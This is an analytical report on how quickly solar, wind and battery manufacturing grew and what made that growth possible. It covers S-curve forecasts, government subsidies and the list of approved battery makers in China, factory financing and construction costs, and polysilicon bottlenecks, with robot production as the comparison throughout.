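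*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted S-curves to the growth of wind and solar power in individual countries. It covered the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity (Breakthrough Institute, *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*). Most countries where growth was steady enough to fit a curve had already passed the inflection point, where growth peaks. At that peak, onshore wind typically gained 0.8% of a country's total electricity supply a year, and solar gained 0.6%. Some small countries grew much faster, such as Chile, where solar gained 1.8% a year, but large countries rarely exceeded 1.1% for solar.

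Countries that started later did not reach higher peaks, even though they could learn from the pioneers. The researchers argue that whatever delayed wind and solar in those countries, such as less favourable economic and political conditions, also slowed their later growth.

If a country's electricity use is steady and solar's share of it rises by the same number of percentage points each year, the country buys roughly the same number of panels each year. World panel production kept doubling partly because more countries started buying. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, found that solar had "taken off" in 90 countries by 2023, meaning that its growth there had become consistent. The paper projects that solar will take only 15 years to spread from 10% to 90% of the countries where it will eventually take off. After that,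 few new countries will be left to add to demand.

*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers as the 2021 study, concludes that wind and solar don't follow a simple S-curve. Growth accelerates only briefly, until the technology supplies about 3% of a country's electricity. A long period of steadier growth follows, at around 0.7 percentage points a year, with pulses and lulls. The paper also shows that an apparent peak in growth can be temporary. In countries including China and Australia, growth slowed and then picked up to a faster pace than before. Policy changes often trigger such pulses.

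These pulses make simple curves poor forecasting tools. In *Probabilistic projections*, Jakhmola and colleagues tested several methods by using data up to 2015 to predict each technology's share of the world's electricity supply in 2023.

| Method | Solar, 2023 | Onshore wind, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 12% | 13% |
| Logistic curve | 1.5% | 5% |
| PROLONG, median | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Actual share | 5.3% | 7% |

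For solar, the exponential forecast was 2.3 times too high and the logistic forecast was 3.5 times too low, so assuming in 2015 that growth was about to level off would have led to the larger error.

PROLONG is the researchers' own model. They simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries that adopt a technology at different times and in one or two pulses of growth. They then trained a machine-learning program to predict a world's later growth from its countries' early data. The model also did better than the simple curves on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones, whose spread is largely complete.

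In PROLONG's median projection, solar supplies 12.3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and 19.6% in 2040. Its share grows by about 1 percentage point a year until 2030 and 0.7 points a year after that. If the projection is right, solar manufacturing is near its last doubling, unless electricity use grows very quickly or replacing old panels becomes a large market.

Recent data point to faster growth. Solar generation grew by 30% in 2025, the highest rate in eight years, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember reported by PV Tech. It increased tenfold in ten years, which is still a doubling roughly every three years. This growth can't continue for very long, however. Solar supplied 5.3% of electricity in 2023, and if it kept doubling every three years, it would supply all of today's electricity by about 2036.

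### Should robots be compared with the winners?

Selection bias is less of a concern if robots can do most manual work cheaply, as most robot forecasts assume, because demand for them would be enormous. Heat pumps are a poor comparison for such a product, since uncertain demand was one reason their manufacturers expanded slowly. Denain and Rivière think demand for capable robots could be far larger in economic terms than any of the wartime shocks. Robot makers could raise more capital and would have stronger reasons to clear every bottleneck. But unlike wartime manufacturers, they could not count on a government to order whole industries to switch to their product.

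Robots that can do existing jobs would also have a ready market, an advantage that wind and solar had over hydrogen. Odenweller and colleagues point out that wind and solar companies sold electricity, which already had customers and a grid to carry it. Hydrogen producers need new customers, new pipelines and new supply at the same time. In late 2023, the IEA found that companies had committed to less than 10% of the electrolyser factories they had announced.

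That market is also so large that the S-curve's slowdown might come late. Denain and Rivière note that billions of people do physical work. Within countries, wind and solar growth tends to stop accelerating at 3% of the market. If robot growth did the same, there would be 30 million robots for every billion workers by then. This is only an analogy, since land, power grids and local opposition help to slow wind and solar and may matter much less for robots.

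The reply is a reason to choose industries with strong demand, not industries that grew fast, so slower cases such as artillery shells may belong in the comparison too. American and European governments wanted far more shells after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and production still took 16 months to double. That is faster than solar's average, but American fighter plane production doubled in half the time.

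The reply also depends on robots being worth buying, which Lee did not assume in his debate with Cotra. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that robots will be worth buying by 2030 should use the growth rates of successful industries in only half of the scenarios, and much slower growth in the rest.

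## How much of the growth came from government support and demand?

Government subsidies created most of the demand for solar panels until the mid-2010s, and without them production would probably have stopped growing after 2010. Estimates for electric-vehicle batteries vary more, but they also suggest that subsidies greatly increased sales. China's central government did much to create domestic demand and steer it towards Chinese battery makers. In solar, local governments and private companies led factory construction and kept building when there were already too many factories.

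### German demand and Chinese exports

In the 2000s, solar electricity was too expensive to compete with other sources in most places, so panels sold mainly where governments subsidised them. The most important subsidy was the feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for each kilowatt-hour that a solar system generates. Governments fix this price when the owner invests, typically at a level far above what other power plants receive (Gerarden 2022, *Demanding Innovation*).

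Germany introduced feed-in tariffs in 1990, with one category for wind and solar power. A 2000 law set different tariffs for different energy sources, according to PV Tech's *Can Germany's energy system cope with even more PV electricity*, and many other countries adopted similar laws. From 2004 to 2007, Germany made up more than half of the world solar market. This demand caused a shortage of silicon, according to Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016). Solar companies had largely relied on silicon from the computer-chip industry, but a chip uses square millimetres of it and a panel uses square metres. Panel prices hardly changed from their 2003 level.

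Between 2004 and 2007, a rare period when customers wanted more solar modules than manufacturers could supply, world module capacity doubled every 1.3 years but output only every 1.7 years, according to Masson and colleagues' data. One would expect this gap if module factories were short of silicon, though the addition of Chinese factories to the data in 2006 may explain part of it.

Chinese companies built their industry on this foreign demand. *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (Nahm, 2023) describes how Chinese scientists trained abroad, often at the University of New South Wales in Australia, then returned to their home towns and founded solar companies. Their companies bought American and European machines with the key technology built in, and exported more than 90% of what they made. Germany also gained because it produced more of the manufacturing equipment, according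 to *Survey of Photovoltaic Industry and Policy in Germany and China* (Climate Policy Initiative, 2011). Quitzow, a researcher at the German institute RIFS, argues that the German tariff triggered the development of China's solar industry, which then helped speed up developments in Germany.

After 2008, markets in countries such as Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic boomed and collapsed. Energy Transition calls Germany the "buyer of last resort" in this period, the only country that reliably absorbed the excess production.

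### China becomes the largest buyer

China's government began to subsidise solar installations on a large scale in 2009, when the financial crisis had cut demand in Europe. Its Golden Sun programme paid 50% to 70% of the initial cost of approved projects. In July 2011 it introduced a nationwide feed-in tariff of 1.15 yuan per kilowatt-hour for projects finished by the end of that year, and 1 yuan for later ones. These rates were generous, since developers bidding to build desert solar plants in 2010 had accepted between 0.73 and 0.99 yuan, and Xu and colleagues report that the price of a complete solar system fell by another 30% in 2011.

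Solar installations in China rose from 0.5 GW in 2010 to 2.5 GW in 2011. Fischer (2012) observed that even the "half-hearted" introduction of a tariff had set off a boom. However, Chinese factories made 21 GW of modules in 2011, so the home market could have absorbed only about 12% of them. To pay for more installations, the government doubled a surcharge on electricity bills, which would raise 20 to 24 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion to $4 billion) a year for renewable power. It also raised its 2015 target for total installed solar capacity from 10 GW to 15 GW.

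China could cut subsidies once panels had become cheap. In late 2015 the government began reducing the payments in steps, but installations still reached the 2020 target three years early. The government then replaced fixed subsidies with competitive bidding. Nahm reports that by then efficient panels in western China could produce electricity as cheaply as the grid supplied it. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports that world panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019. In 2023 China installed 217 GW, about as much as all other countries combined.

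### What would have happened without solar subsidies?

Solar panel sales closely followed changes in feed-in tariffs. Gerarden shows that demand in Japan was low until the government introduced a feed-in tariff after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Demand fell in 2015 when the government cut the tariff, even though panels were getting cheaper. German sales fell in the same way after the second quarter of 2012.

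To estimate the total effect, Gerarden built a model of buyers and manufacturers, fitted it to data for 2010 to 2015, and ran it without subsidies. The model divides the world into Germany, Japan, the United States and everywhere else, and includes the 15 companies that made about 70% of conventional panels. Without subsidies, buyers would have installed 51% fewer gigawatts over the six years. The reduction grows to 78% after allowing for innovation, because manufacturers with fewer customers would have invested less in making panels more efficient and cheaper to produce.

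These results suggest that subsidies accounted for all of the industry's growth in this period. Factories made about 243 GW of modules from 2010 to 2015. A 51% cut in output would have left an average of about 20 GW a year, slightly below 2010 output, and a 78% cut would have left about 9 GW. The 78% figure is less certain because it depends on how much efficiency lowers costs, and Gerarden estimates that efficiency gains explain anywhere from 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs.

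German subsidies also increased solar installations in other countries, because they led manufacturers to innovate more, which lowered prices everywhere. Gerarden estimates that 86% of the extra installations that resulted from this innovation were outside Germany.

### Subsidies for electric vehicles

Most large lithium-ion batteries go into vehicles, so subsidies for electric cars also created demand for batteries. China's central government subsidised buyers from 2010 to 2022, by amounts that depended on the car's driving range. The American think tank CSIS estimates that government support for electric vehicles in China totalled $230.9 billion between 2009 and 2023. This total includes rebates, exemption from a 10% sales tax, charging stations, research programmes and government purchases of vehicles.

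According to CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma*, support averaged about $6.7 billion a year until 2017, roughly tripled in 2018–2020, and then rose sharply again. But sales grew faster, so support fell from more than 40% of the value of electric-car sales before 2017 to just over 11% in 2023, NBC Los Angeles reported. More than half of the total came from a tax exemption, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Electric Vehicles Received 321 Trillion Won in Subsidies Over 15 Years*. The exemption grew automatically with sales, from less than $10 billion in 2020 to about $40 billion in 2023.

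These totals leave out the payments China has offered since 2024 to drivers who trade in an old car for an electric one. Batteries also have a growing market outside transport, including grid storage.

In *Drive Down the Cost* (2025), Barwick, Kwon and colleagues tried to measure how much buyer subsidies increased electric-vehicle sales. They used data on sales, subsidies and battery suppliers in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Battery costs are trade secrets, so the researchers inferred them from car prices. They estimated how strongly buyers respond to prices, worked out the profit margins of carmakers and battery makers, and subtracted those margins.

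They also separated two reasons why batteries became cheaper: technological progress across the industry, and learning by doing, which is the savings a company makes as it gains production experience. To isolate learning by doing, they compared suppliers that gained experience at different speeds because of government policy, for example because their batteries went into cars that qualified for larger subsidies.

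*It's Not Just Subsidies*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports revised results in which a battery maker's costs fell by 9.2% each time it doubled its cumulative production. This learning explains 42% of the total fall in costs, and industry-wide progress explains another 34%. Studies that use industry averages usually find learning rates of 20% to 28%, but Barwick and colleagues argue that these often count general technological progress as learning.

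Subsidies and learning reinforced each other, because extra sales gave battery makers more experience and made the next batteries cheaper.

| Modelled scenario, 13 countries, 2013–2020 | Electric-vehicle sales (neither = 100) |
|---|---|
| Neither subsidies nor learning | 100 |
| Subsidies only | 128 |
| Learning only | 195 |
| Both, as happened | 304 |

Removing subsidies while leaving learning in place would have reduced sales by 36%, from 304 to 195. This effect is much smaller than the one Gerarden found for solar. It probably understates the role of governments, because the study counts only subsidies to buyers. In China these came to $22.3 billion, whereas the CSIS figures imply about $120 billion of support of all kinds up to 2020. The model also takes the companies in the market and the locations of their factories as given, so it can't be used to estimate how many battery factories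 were built because of subsidies.

*Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) finds that the Chinese industry depended on subsidies far more. In its simulation without purchase subsidies, BYD, Tesla and newer electric-car companies keep only 16% to 27% of their 2024 electric-vehicle business, and traditional state-owned carmakers keep 11%. The paper points out that subsidies to early buyers can also affect later battery costs, the number of models on sale and their driving range, which might explain the larger effect. The two studies also cover different countries and years, so a single figure for the effect of subsidies on battery demand would be misleading.

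Electric-vehicle subsidies added more sales per dollar in China than in the United States and Canada. Barwick and colleagues estimate that China's subsidies added 2.7 million sales, at a cost of about $8,200 per additional car. In the United States and Canada, $13.1 billion of American subsidies added 750,000 sales, at about $17,500 each. The researchers attribute China's large increase partly to buyers who were more sensitive to price.

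### The list of approved battery makers

From January 2016 to June 2019, electric cars qualified for Chinese subsidies only if their batteries came from a government-approved manufacturer, and all the approved manufacturers were Chinese. Korean and Japanese companies made cheaper batteries at the time, so the rule pushed some Chinese carmakers towards more expensive suppliers.

In Barwick and colleagues' model, the list increased Chinese battery makers' sales by 24% between 2016 and 2020 and reduced foreign companies' sales by 14%. The extra experience helped CATL and BYD, the two largest Chinese producers, catch up. In 2014, the leading Chinese companies' batteries cost $750 per kilowatt-hour to make on average, compared with $650 in South Korea and $550 in Japan. The Chinese companies matched Korean costs by 2018 and Japanese costs by 2020. Outside China, the share of electric-car models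 with Chinese batteries rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 11% in 2020.

The list moved production to China more than it increased the world total. Chinese buyers paid more for their cars, and the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada together lost $7.6 billion, according to the revised estimates. Barwick and colleagues find that China itself would have lost more than it gained if it had introduced the list five years later, because the foreign companies' lead in experience would have been wider and there would have been less left to learn.

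*Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in North America between adding battery factories and increasing electric-car sales. Subsidies for electric-car buyers increase the number of battery-cell factories there by about 7%. Requiring local content roughly quadruples that increase, but it also makes cars more expensive and cancels more than half of the sales growth that subsidies alone would bring.

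Financial support also seems to encourage innovation. In *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues found that when carmakers and battery producers received 10% more in financial incentives for electric vehicles, their innovation in the field rose about 4%.

### Land, loans and local officials

Chinese city governments competed to attract solar factories. From 2007 they offered cheap land, tax breaks, subsidies and cash investments. In 2018, for example, Hefei offered to pay 12% of the cost of a new solar production line. The city of Wuxi worked closely with the manufacturer Suntech, and Xinyu with LDK Solar. Local officials had a personal interest in these companies because officials' promotions depended partly on local growth and employment.

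Credit was probably more important than grants. According to Nahm, state-owned banks lent solar companies large sums, often with guarantees from local governments or state-owned companies. These guarantees gave banks less reason to worry about whether a factory would make money. Banks kept lending after European demand had fallen and the world had more factories than it needed, which helped cause the price collapse of 2011 to 2013.

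Nobody has a reliable total for this support. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that city solar subsidies cost about 3 billion yuan in 2010, while official company accounts show 2 billion. Xu and colleagues put the industry's output that year at 300 billion yuan, so both figures are around 1% of output. But the 3 billion yuan estimate covers only cities with a formal solar subsidy, so it would miss a guaranteed loan anywhere else. Central government research funding was smaller, at about 500 million yuan a year around 2011.

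### Which city subsidies worked?

Only some Chinese cities offered solar subsidies, and they did so at different times, so researchers can estimate the subsidies' effect by comparing cities. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues searched a database of Chinese laws and found 78 subsidy policies in 43 of the country's 358 cities. They compared the cities that adopted subsidies with a weighted average of cities that never did, choosing the weights so that the two groups' solar industries had developed in the same way beforehand. The later gap between the two groups is their estimate of the subsidies' effect.

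The table below converts their results into approximate multiples. A value of 2 means a city had about twice as much as it would have without the subsidy.

| Outcome in the city | Subsidies for installing panels | Production subsidies | Production and innovation subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module capacity, 2004–2013 | 1.8 (not significant) | 12 | 19 |
| Solar companies' revenue, 2004–2020 | 1.1 (not significant) | 5.9 | 12 |
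| Patents, 2004–2020 | 1.3 (not significant) | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Number of solar companies, 2004–2020 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The multiples for capacity and revenue are large partly because many cities started with almost no solar industry. Adopting any subsidy added an average of 371 million yuan in revenue per city per year. The effects lasted more than a decade, and many of the patents were for improvements to the production process, which suggests that companies were learning from making more panels.

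Subsidies for installing panels had no clear effect on local manufacturing, but the estimates are imprecise. For revenue, they are consistent with anything from a 38% fall to an 83% rise. The local effect is also likely to be weak because a city that pays residents to install panels can't ensure that they buy from local factories. Gerarden's results show that subsidies to buyers can have a very large effect on production worldwide. These subsidies determined how many panels the world's factories could sell. Production subsidies influenced which cities got the factories.

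Subsidised cities could have grown by taking business from other cities, with no gain to the national industry. To check this, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues modelled the whole Chinese industry. They conclude that city subsidies explain 45% of the growth in innovation between 2006 and 2020, 38% of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices.

These are shares of the changes in the model, which are much smaller than the changes in the real industry. In the model, prices halved with subsidies and fell by a quarter without them. Actual panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019. Dividing modelled revenue by modelled prices suggests that the subsidies increased the quantity produced 2.8-fold by 2020, or about one and a half extra doublings. World module output doubled about five and a half times between 2007 and 2020, so city subsidies appear to have been important but not the main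 cause of growth.

The researchers also estimate that spending the same money mainly on innovation would have raised consumers' gains from 12% to 52%, because companies learn from each other's discoveries. This estimate comes from the model, since no city offered innovation subsidies without production subsidies.

Subsidies can also enlarge an industry without producing much benefit. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes Kalouptsidi's study of Chinese shipbuilding, which inferred hidden subsidies from a 13% to 20% fall in shipyards' costs after 2006. Without subsidies, the industry would have been half the size. But the gains were small compared with their cost of about $4 billion, and work moved from low-cost Japanese shipyards to more expensive Chinese ones.

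### Was the expansion coordinated?

China's government named solar a strategic sector in its Tenth Five-Year Plan, for 2001 to 2005, and a "strategic emerging industry" in 2010. It also owned the banks that lent to manufacturers, and later created the home market that kept many of them in business. Nahm rejects the common view that the industry was the product of a national master plan, but says that the 2010 designation encouraged local officials and state-owned banks to keep lending.

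The order of events doesn't fit a central plan very well. Chinese solar companies grew for most of a decade by selling abroad before Beijing offered large subsidies to domestic buyers. Beijing had supported demand for wind power since 1997, and state-owned companies often dominated that industry, whereas returning scientists founded many of the early solar companies. Nahm argues that the central government mostly reacted to problems that local governments had caused. It created demand in 2009 to prevent a wave of bankruptcies and tried to deal with overcapacity from 2013, but it never fully gained control of the sector.

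Local initiative is normal in Chinese industrial policy. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues cite an analysis of 770,000 policy documents, 84% of which came from governments below the national level. In their model, giving every city the same solar subsidies from 2007, at the same total cost, produces almost the same gain for consumers as the varied subsidies that cities actually adopted, which suggests that central planning of the subsidies would have made little difference. This comparison tests only the distribution of subsidies, so it provides little evidence on whether rivalry between cities made their companies more competitive.

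"Coordinated" describes batteries better. The central government set the subsidies for car buyers and the list of batteries that qualified, and it ended the list when it chose to. It didn't have to run the companies that benefited. Xing, Liu and Zhang attribute the rise of China's electric-vehicle industry to government policy combined with intense competition, and argue that neither would have been enough alone. The simulation in *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* is consistent with this, since state-owned carmakers lose the most when subsidies disappear.

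### What would another industry need?

To grow at solar's pace, a new industry needs customers who will keep buying more, but it doesn't need a national production plan. If its product costs more than customers will pay, somebody has to cover the difference. In solar, subsidies did this for about 15 years, from Germany's 2000 law to China's first subsidy cuts. Foreign governments can provide much of the demand, as Germany did for Chinese factories, if trade stays open. Cheap credit can then help companies build factories quickly, but it doesn't create buyers for what they make.

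From 2010 to 2015, solar's growth depended on how much governments would pay for solar power, so a product that sold without subsidies might have grown faster. This weakens the case for treating solar's average growth as a limit on how fast robot production could grow. The silicon shortage of 2004 to 2007 is better evidence of a physical limit, but even then output doubled in less than two years, though from a very small base.

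Governments could afford to subsidise the first few doublings of robot production. At $20,000 each, a million robots a year would be worth $20 billion. Before 2017, China's support for electric vehicles exceeded 40% of their value. Subsidising robots at 40% would cost $8 billion a year, not much more than China was spending on electric vehicles at the time. China's support had fallen to 11% by 2023, but at a billion robots a year, even that share would cost $2.2 trillion. Most buyers would have to be willing to pay full price long before production reached that level.

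## How were so many factories paid for, equipped and opened so quickly?

Solar companies needed loans and share issues to expand as fast as they did, because profits alone could have doubled their capacity about every four years at best. Factories also became cheaper to build. In the United States, a complete set of solar plants cost about two-thirds less per watt in 2025 than in 2014, mainly because each silicon wafer yielded more power. Chinese companies can open a new factory in about a year, half the time it usually takes in the West.

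### How much growth can profits pay for?

A manufacturer's growth rate depends on how much new capacity it can afford. For each watt of yearly capacity it already has, this is roughly

g = (u × m × p + f) / k − d

Here u is utilisation and p is the price of a watt of product. The cash margin, m, is the share of each sale left after materials, wages, overheads and tax. Lenders and shareholders supply f dollars a year. Capital intensity, k, is the cost of a watt of new yearly capacity, and d is the share of capacity that retires each year.

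Powell, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *The capital intensity of photovoltaics manufacturing*, provide most of the numbers for a worked example. They modelled an American factory in late 2014 that buys polysilicon and turns it into finished modules. The factory costs $0.68 to build per watt of yearly capacity. Its modules must sell for $0.85 per watt to give investors an adequate return, and 15% of that price, or about $0.13, is operating profit. After a 28% tax, $0.09 remains. The company also keeps the roughly $0.10 that its accounts deduct as depreciation, the plant's gradual loss of value over seven years, because depreciation isn't a cash payment. It therefore has $0.19 of cash to spend for each watt sold.

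If the factory runs at full capacity, a seventh of its capacity retires each year and nobody lends it anything, then

g = 0.19 / 0.68 − 1/7 = 28% − 14% = 14%

which is a doubling about every five years. Powell and colleagues get only 9%, because they also deduct interest and set aside three months' running costs. If the company borrows a dollar for every dollar of profit it reinvests, they get 19%.

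Real factories rarely run at full capacity. The IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2024 Annex* (2024) treats 85% utilisation as high but feasible, and solar module factories averaged 66% between 2010 and 2014. But retirements are lower in a growing industry, because most of its plants are young. In 2021, Jäger-Waldau reported that manufacturers had opened two-thirds of the world's module capacity after 2017. The last column of the table accounts for these lower retirements by assuming that every plant lasts exactly seven years and that capacity has been growing steadily.

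| Utilisation | Self-financed growth if a seventh of capacity retires each year | Self-financed growth if most plants are young |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% a year | 20% a year |
| 85% | 9% | 14% |
| 66% | 4% | 7% |

All of these rates are below the 26% a year needed to double capacity every three years. The rates in the lower rows are probably too high, because a half-idle factory still pays its overheads and so earns a smaller margin.

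World module capacity grew by 51% a year between 2003 and 2013. At 2014 costs, outside money would have had to cover between half and nearly three-quarters of the cost of new plants, depending on utilisation and retirements. Powell and colleagues calculate that their model company would have needed about $5 of debt for every dollar of shareholders' money to grow that fast. The calculation is only a rough guide to the real industry, which was mostly in China, where plants were cheaper and state-owned banks lent freely. Higher prices would also have helped, but an operating margin of 25%, with equal amounts of debt and shareholders' money, would have raised growth to only 39% a year.

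Borrowing on this scale is risky in an industry whose profits swing from year to year. Suntech, once the world's largest module maker, expanded rapidly on credit and went bankrupt.

### How much cheaper did factories become?

*The Capital Intensity of Photovoltaics Manufacturing* (Basore, 2015) breaks down the American cost by stage. *Solar PV Supply Chain Cost Tool* (Ayres and Gilmanova, 2026) gives recent equipment and building costs for several countries. The polysilicon figures for 2025 are based on an assumed 2.1 grams per watt.

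| Cost of new capacity ($ million per GW a year) | United States, 2014 | United States, 2025 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 330 | 74 | 34 |
| Ingots and wafers | 250 | 115 | 60 |
| Cells | 300 | 110 | 55 |
| Modules | 130 | 60 | 25 |
| All stages | 1,010 | 359 | 174 |

The American cost fell by 64% in 11 years, even before adjusting for inflation. The Chinese cost was half the American cost in 2025, which fits the IEA's estimate that solar, wind and battery factories in the United States and Europe cost 70% to 130% more per unit of capacity than Chinese ones.

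Actual spending gives a similar figure for solar. Companies invested about $80 billion in solar factories in 2023 and added 386 GW of module capacity, or about $210 million per GW. This is approximate because they added different amounts of capacity at other stages of production.

For batteries, companies invested $110 billion in 2023 and added almost 780 GWh of cell capacity, so the same calculation gives $140 million per GWh. But nearly 70% of that money went into plants due to open in 2024, when capacity grew by only about 580 GWh. Dividing by the 2024 figure instead gives $190 million per GWh. Some of the spending may have gone into plants that make electrode materials, in which case cell factories alone cost less.

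At least one forecast of solar manufacturing was wrong because factories became cheaper to build. In 2015, Basore calculated that solar manufacturers were investing about 7.5 cents per watt but needed to invest 15 cents to replace ageing plants and pay for the capital. Basore assumed that both numbers would stay about the same, and so predicted that solar manufacturing would peak within a few years and then decline. Instead, module capacity grew fifteenfold between 2015 and 2024. Companies invested $80 billion in 2023, which was 7 cents per watt of capacity, or 13 cents per watt of output. The rate of investment had at most doubled, but a watt of new capacity cost about a fifth as much as Basore had assumed.

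Powell and colleagues also considered making a terawatt (1,000 GW) of modules a year, which they thought might appear an "ad absurdum scenario". They estimated that it would cost about $1 trillion. Eight years later, the world's module manufacturing capacity passed a terawatt a year. At Chinese costs in 2025, a terawatt of annual capacity at every stage of production would cost about $174 billion.

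### Why did factories become cheaper?

The largest cause was probably that each wafer came to produce more power. Much of the equipment in a solar factory handles wafers or cells one by one or in batches, so if each cell produces twice as many watts, the same machines have twice the capacity in gigawatts. Powell and colleagues' module had 60 cells and produced 260 watts, or 4.3 watts per cell. Ayres and Gilmanova use 9.7 watts for a typical cell in 2025, which is 2.2 times as much. The American cost of the wafer, cell and module stages fell by a similar factor, 2.4. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because larger wafers need larger machines, and faster or cheaper machines must have offset that extra cost.

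Cells now produce more power because they are larger and more efficient. In the early 2010s a typical wafer was a 156-millimetre square. Ayres and Gilmanova assume a rectangle of 182 by 210 millimetres, which has 57% more area. Average module efficiency rose from the 16% in Powell and colleagues' model to 23.5% for the most common type in 2025, according to the industry roadmap ITRPV (2026). Manufacturers usually needed new equipment to use larger wafers, so companies building new factories gained the most. By 2024, the major producers had agreed on two rectangular formats, which makes it easier for equipment makers to sell the same machines to many customers.

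Polysilicon plants benefited even more, because cells came to need only about 2 grams of silicon per watt, down from 5.6 in 2015. About half of the improvement came from more efficient cells, and the rest came from thinner wafers and less waste when wire saws cut the ingots. Silicon use could fall further, because a finished wafer 130 micrometres thick contains only about 1.2 grams per watt, and manufacturers lose most of the rest as sawdust. Lower silicon use explains roughly two-thirds of the fall in the cost per watt of building polysilicon capacity in America, and cheaper plants explain the remainder.

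Standard equipment helped companies expand quickly. Chinese solar companies at first imported their machines, but Chinese firms later made most of them. EnergyTrend reports that suppliers now offer complete production lines even for back-contact cells, a newer design with all its metal contacts on the rear, but these lines cost more than twice as much as lines for TOPCon, the most common design.

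China's cost advantage comes from cheaper buildings as well as cheaper machines. In Ayres and Gilmanova's data, equipment for the wafer, cell and module stages costs $75 million per GW in China and $140 million in the United States. Buildings and facilities cost $65 million per GW in China and $145 million in the United States, so they account for slightly more than half of the gap. A country that imported Chinese machines at Chinese prices would still pay much more for its factories than China does if construction remained expensive.

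### Did cheaper factories make it easier to grow from profits?

Cheaper factories did little to help companies finance growth from their own profits, because module prices (p in the equation) fell along with factory costs (k). In 2014, a full set of American plants cost $1.01 per watt of yearly capacity and the module had to sell for $0.85 per watt, so the plants cost 1.2 times a year's sales. Ayres and Gilmanova put the cost of a module made entirely in Viet Nam at $0.18 per watt, including profit, which they consider comparable to China. A full set of plants in Viet Nam costs about $0.21 per watt of yearly capacity, again 1.2 times a year's sales. To finance growth of 51% a year at the same profit margin and level of debt, Powell and colleagues' company would have needed factories that cost only 0.19 times its yearly sales.

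Actual prices have been even lower, with ITRPV putting the average module price at $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025. Ayres and Gilmanova assume that machines last five to ten years and buildings 20, so about 11% of a Chinese plant's value wears out each year. To double capacity every three years using its own cash, the industry would need a cash margin of about 70%, even if every factory ran at full capacity. Many manufacturers were selling below cost, so any growth at those prices had to be funded from savings or outside money.

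Slow payment made the problem worse. According to pv magazine's *China deploys 277.57 GW of solar in 2024* (2025), the average time customers took to pay major Chinese manufacturers rose from 69 days in 2023 to 180 days in 2024. At prices then, the extra 111 days tied up about 2.5 cents per watt of annual sales, as much as a Chinese module factory costs to build per watt of annual capacity.

Lower factory costs reduced the amount that lenders, shareholders and governments had to provide. Adding 100 GW of capacity at every stage would have cost about $100 billion at American prices in 2014, but it cost about $17 billion in China in 2025. A few banks and provincial governments can raise $17 billion much more easily than $100 billion.

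### How long does it take to open a factory?

Denain and Rivière collected construction times for car plants and similar factories. Powell and colleagues cite the polysilicon figure as an extreme case.

| Type of project | Time |
|---|---|
| New factory in China, usual | 10–12 months |
| New factory in China, fastest | 6–9 months |
| Tesla's Shanghai car plant, groundbreaking to trial production | 8 months |
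| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Converting an existing American car plant | 6–10 months |
| New polysilicon plant, extreme cases | 18–36 months |

Most of these times are measured to the start of production, and output then takes longer to approach nameplate capacity. Converting an existing plant can save Western companies more than a year. Ford, for example, switched its Louisville plant from petrol cars to electric ones in eight to ten months. Conversion saves less time in China, where companies can build a new factory almost as fast.

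The IEA's investment data give indirect evidence of how quickly solar and battery plants opened. Companies invested roughly $200 billion in clean-technology factories in 2023, and around 40% of that went into plants due to open in 2024, nearly all of them battery plants. Most of the solar factories that companies were paying for in 2023 therefore probably opened that year, while battery factories more often took until the next.

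Longer construction times slow growth, but less than one might expect. Suppose investors order new capacity each year equal to half of what is already running, and nothing retires. If plants take a long time to build, investors ordered the ones opening today when the industry was smaller, so capacity grows more slowly.

| Construction time | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.7 years |
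| 8 months | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 1 year | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 2 years | 30% | 2.7 years |
| 3 years | 25% | 3.1 years |

Building in one year instead of two shortens the doubling time by only about five months. This helps China, but the amount of capacity investors are willing to order matters more. If they ordered twice the existing capacity every year, an industry with one-year construction times would double annually. So if equipment makers and builders could have kept up with the orders, China's construction times did not prevent solar manufacturing from growing faster.

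### Why is polysilicon slower?

Companies can expand cell and module factories one production line at a time, often inside an ordinary industrial building. A polysilicon plant is a chemical works that usually turns silicon metal into a liquid called trichlorosilane, distils the liquid until it is extremely pure, and deposits solid silicon from its vapour onto hot rods inside sealed reactors. The distillation columns, pipes and reactors have to work together before the plant can sell anything. Jäger-Waldau attributes the long construction times and high costs of polysilicon and wafer factories to this kind of complexity.

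Polysilicon plants also use about 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram. A plant making 100,000 tonnes a year would draw about 460 megawatts around the clock, comparable to the output of a medium-sized power station. Buildings and construction make up a much larger share of the cost than at other stages, and few other industries could use the plant if the polysilicon market collapsed, so investors have more to lose if they build too early.

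The difference in construction times helps explain the polysilicon shortage of 2021 and 2022. When demand rose in 2020, manufacturers could add wafer, cell and module lines within months, but new polysilicon plants took much longer to build. By the end of 2021, the world could make at least twice as many wafers, cells and modules as customers wanted, according to IEA figures reported by S&P Global (2022). Polysilicon was still scarce, which pushed up panel prices.

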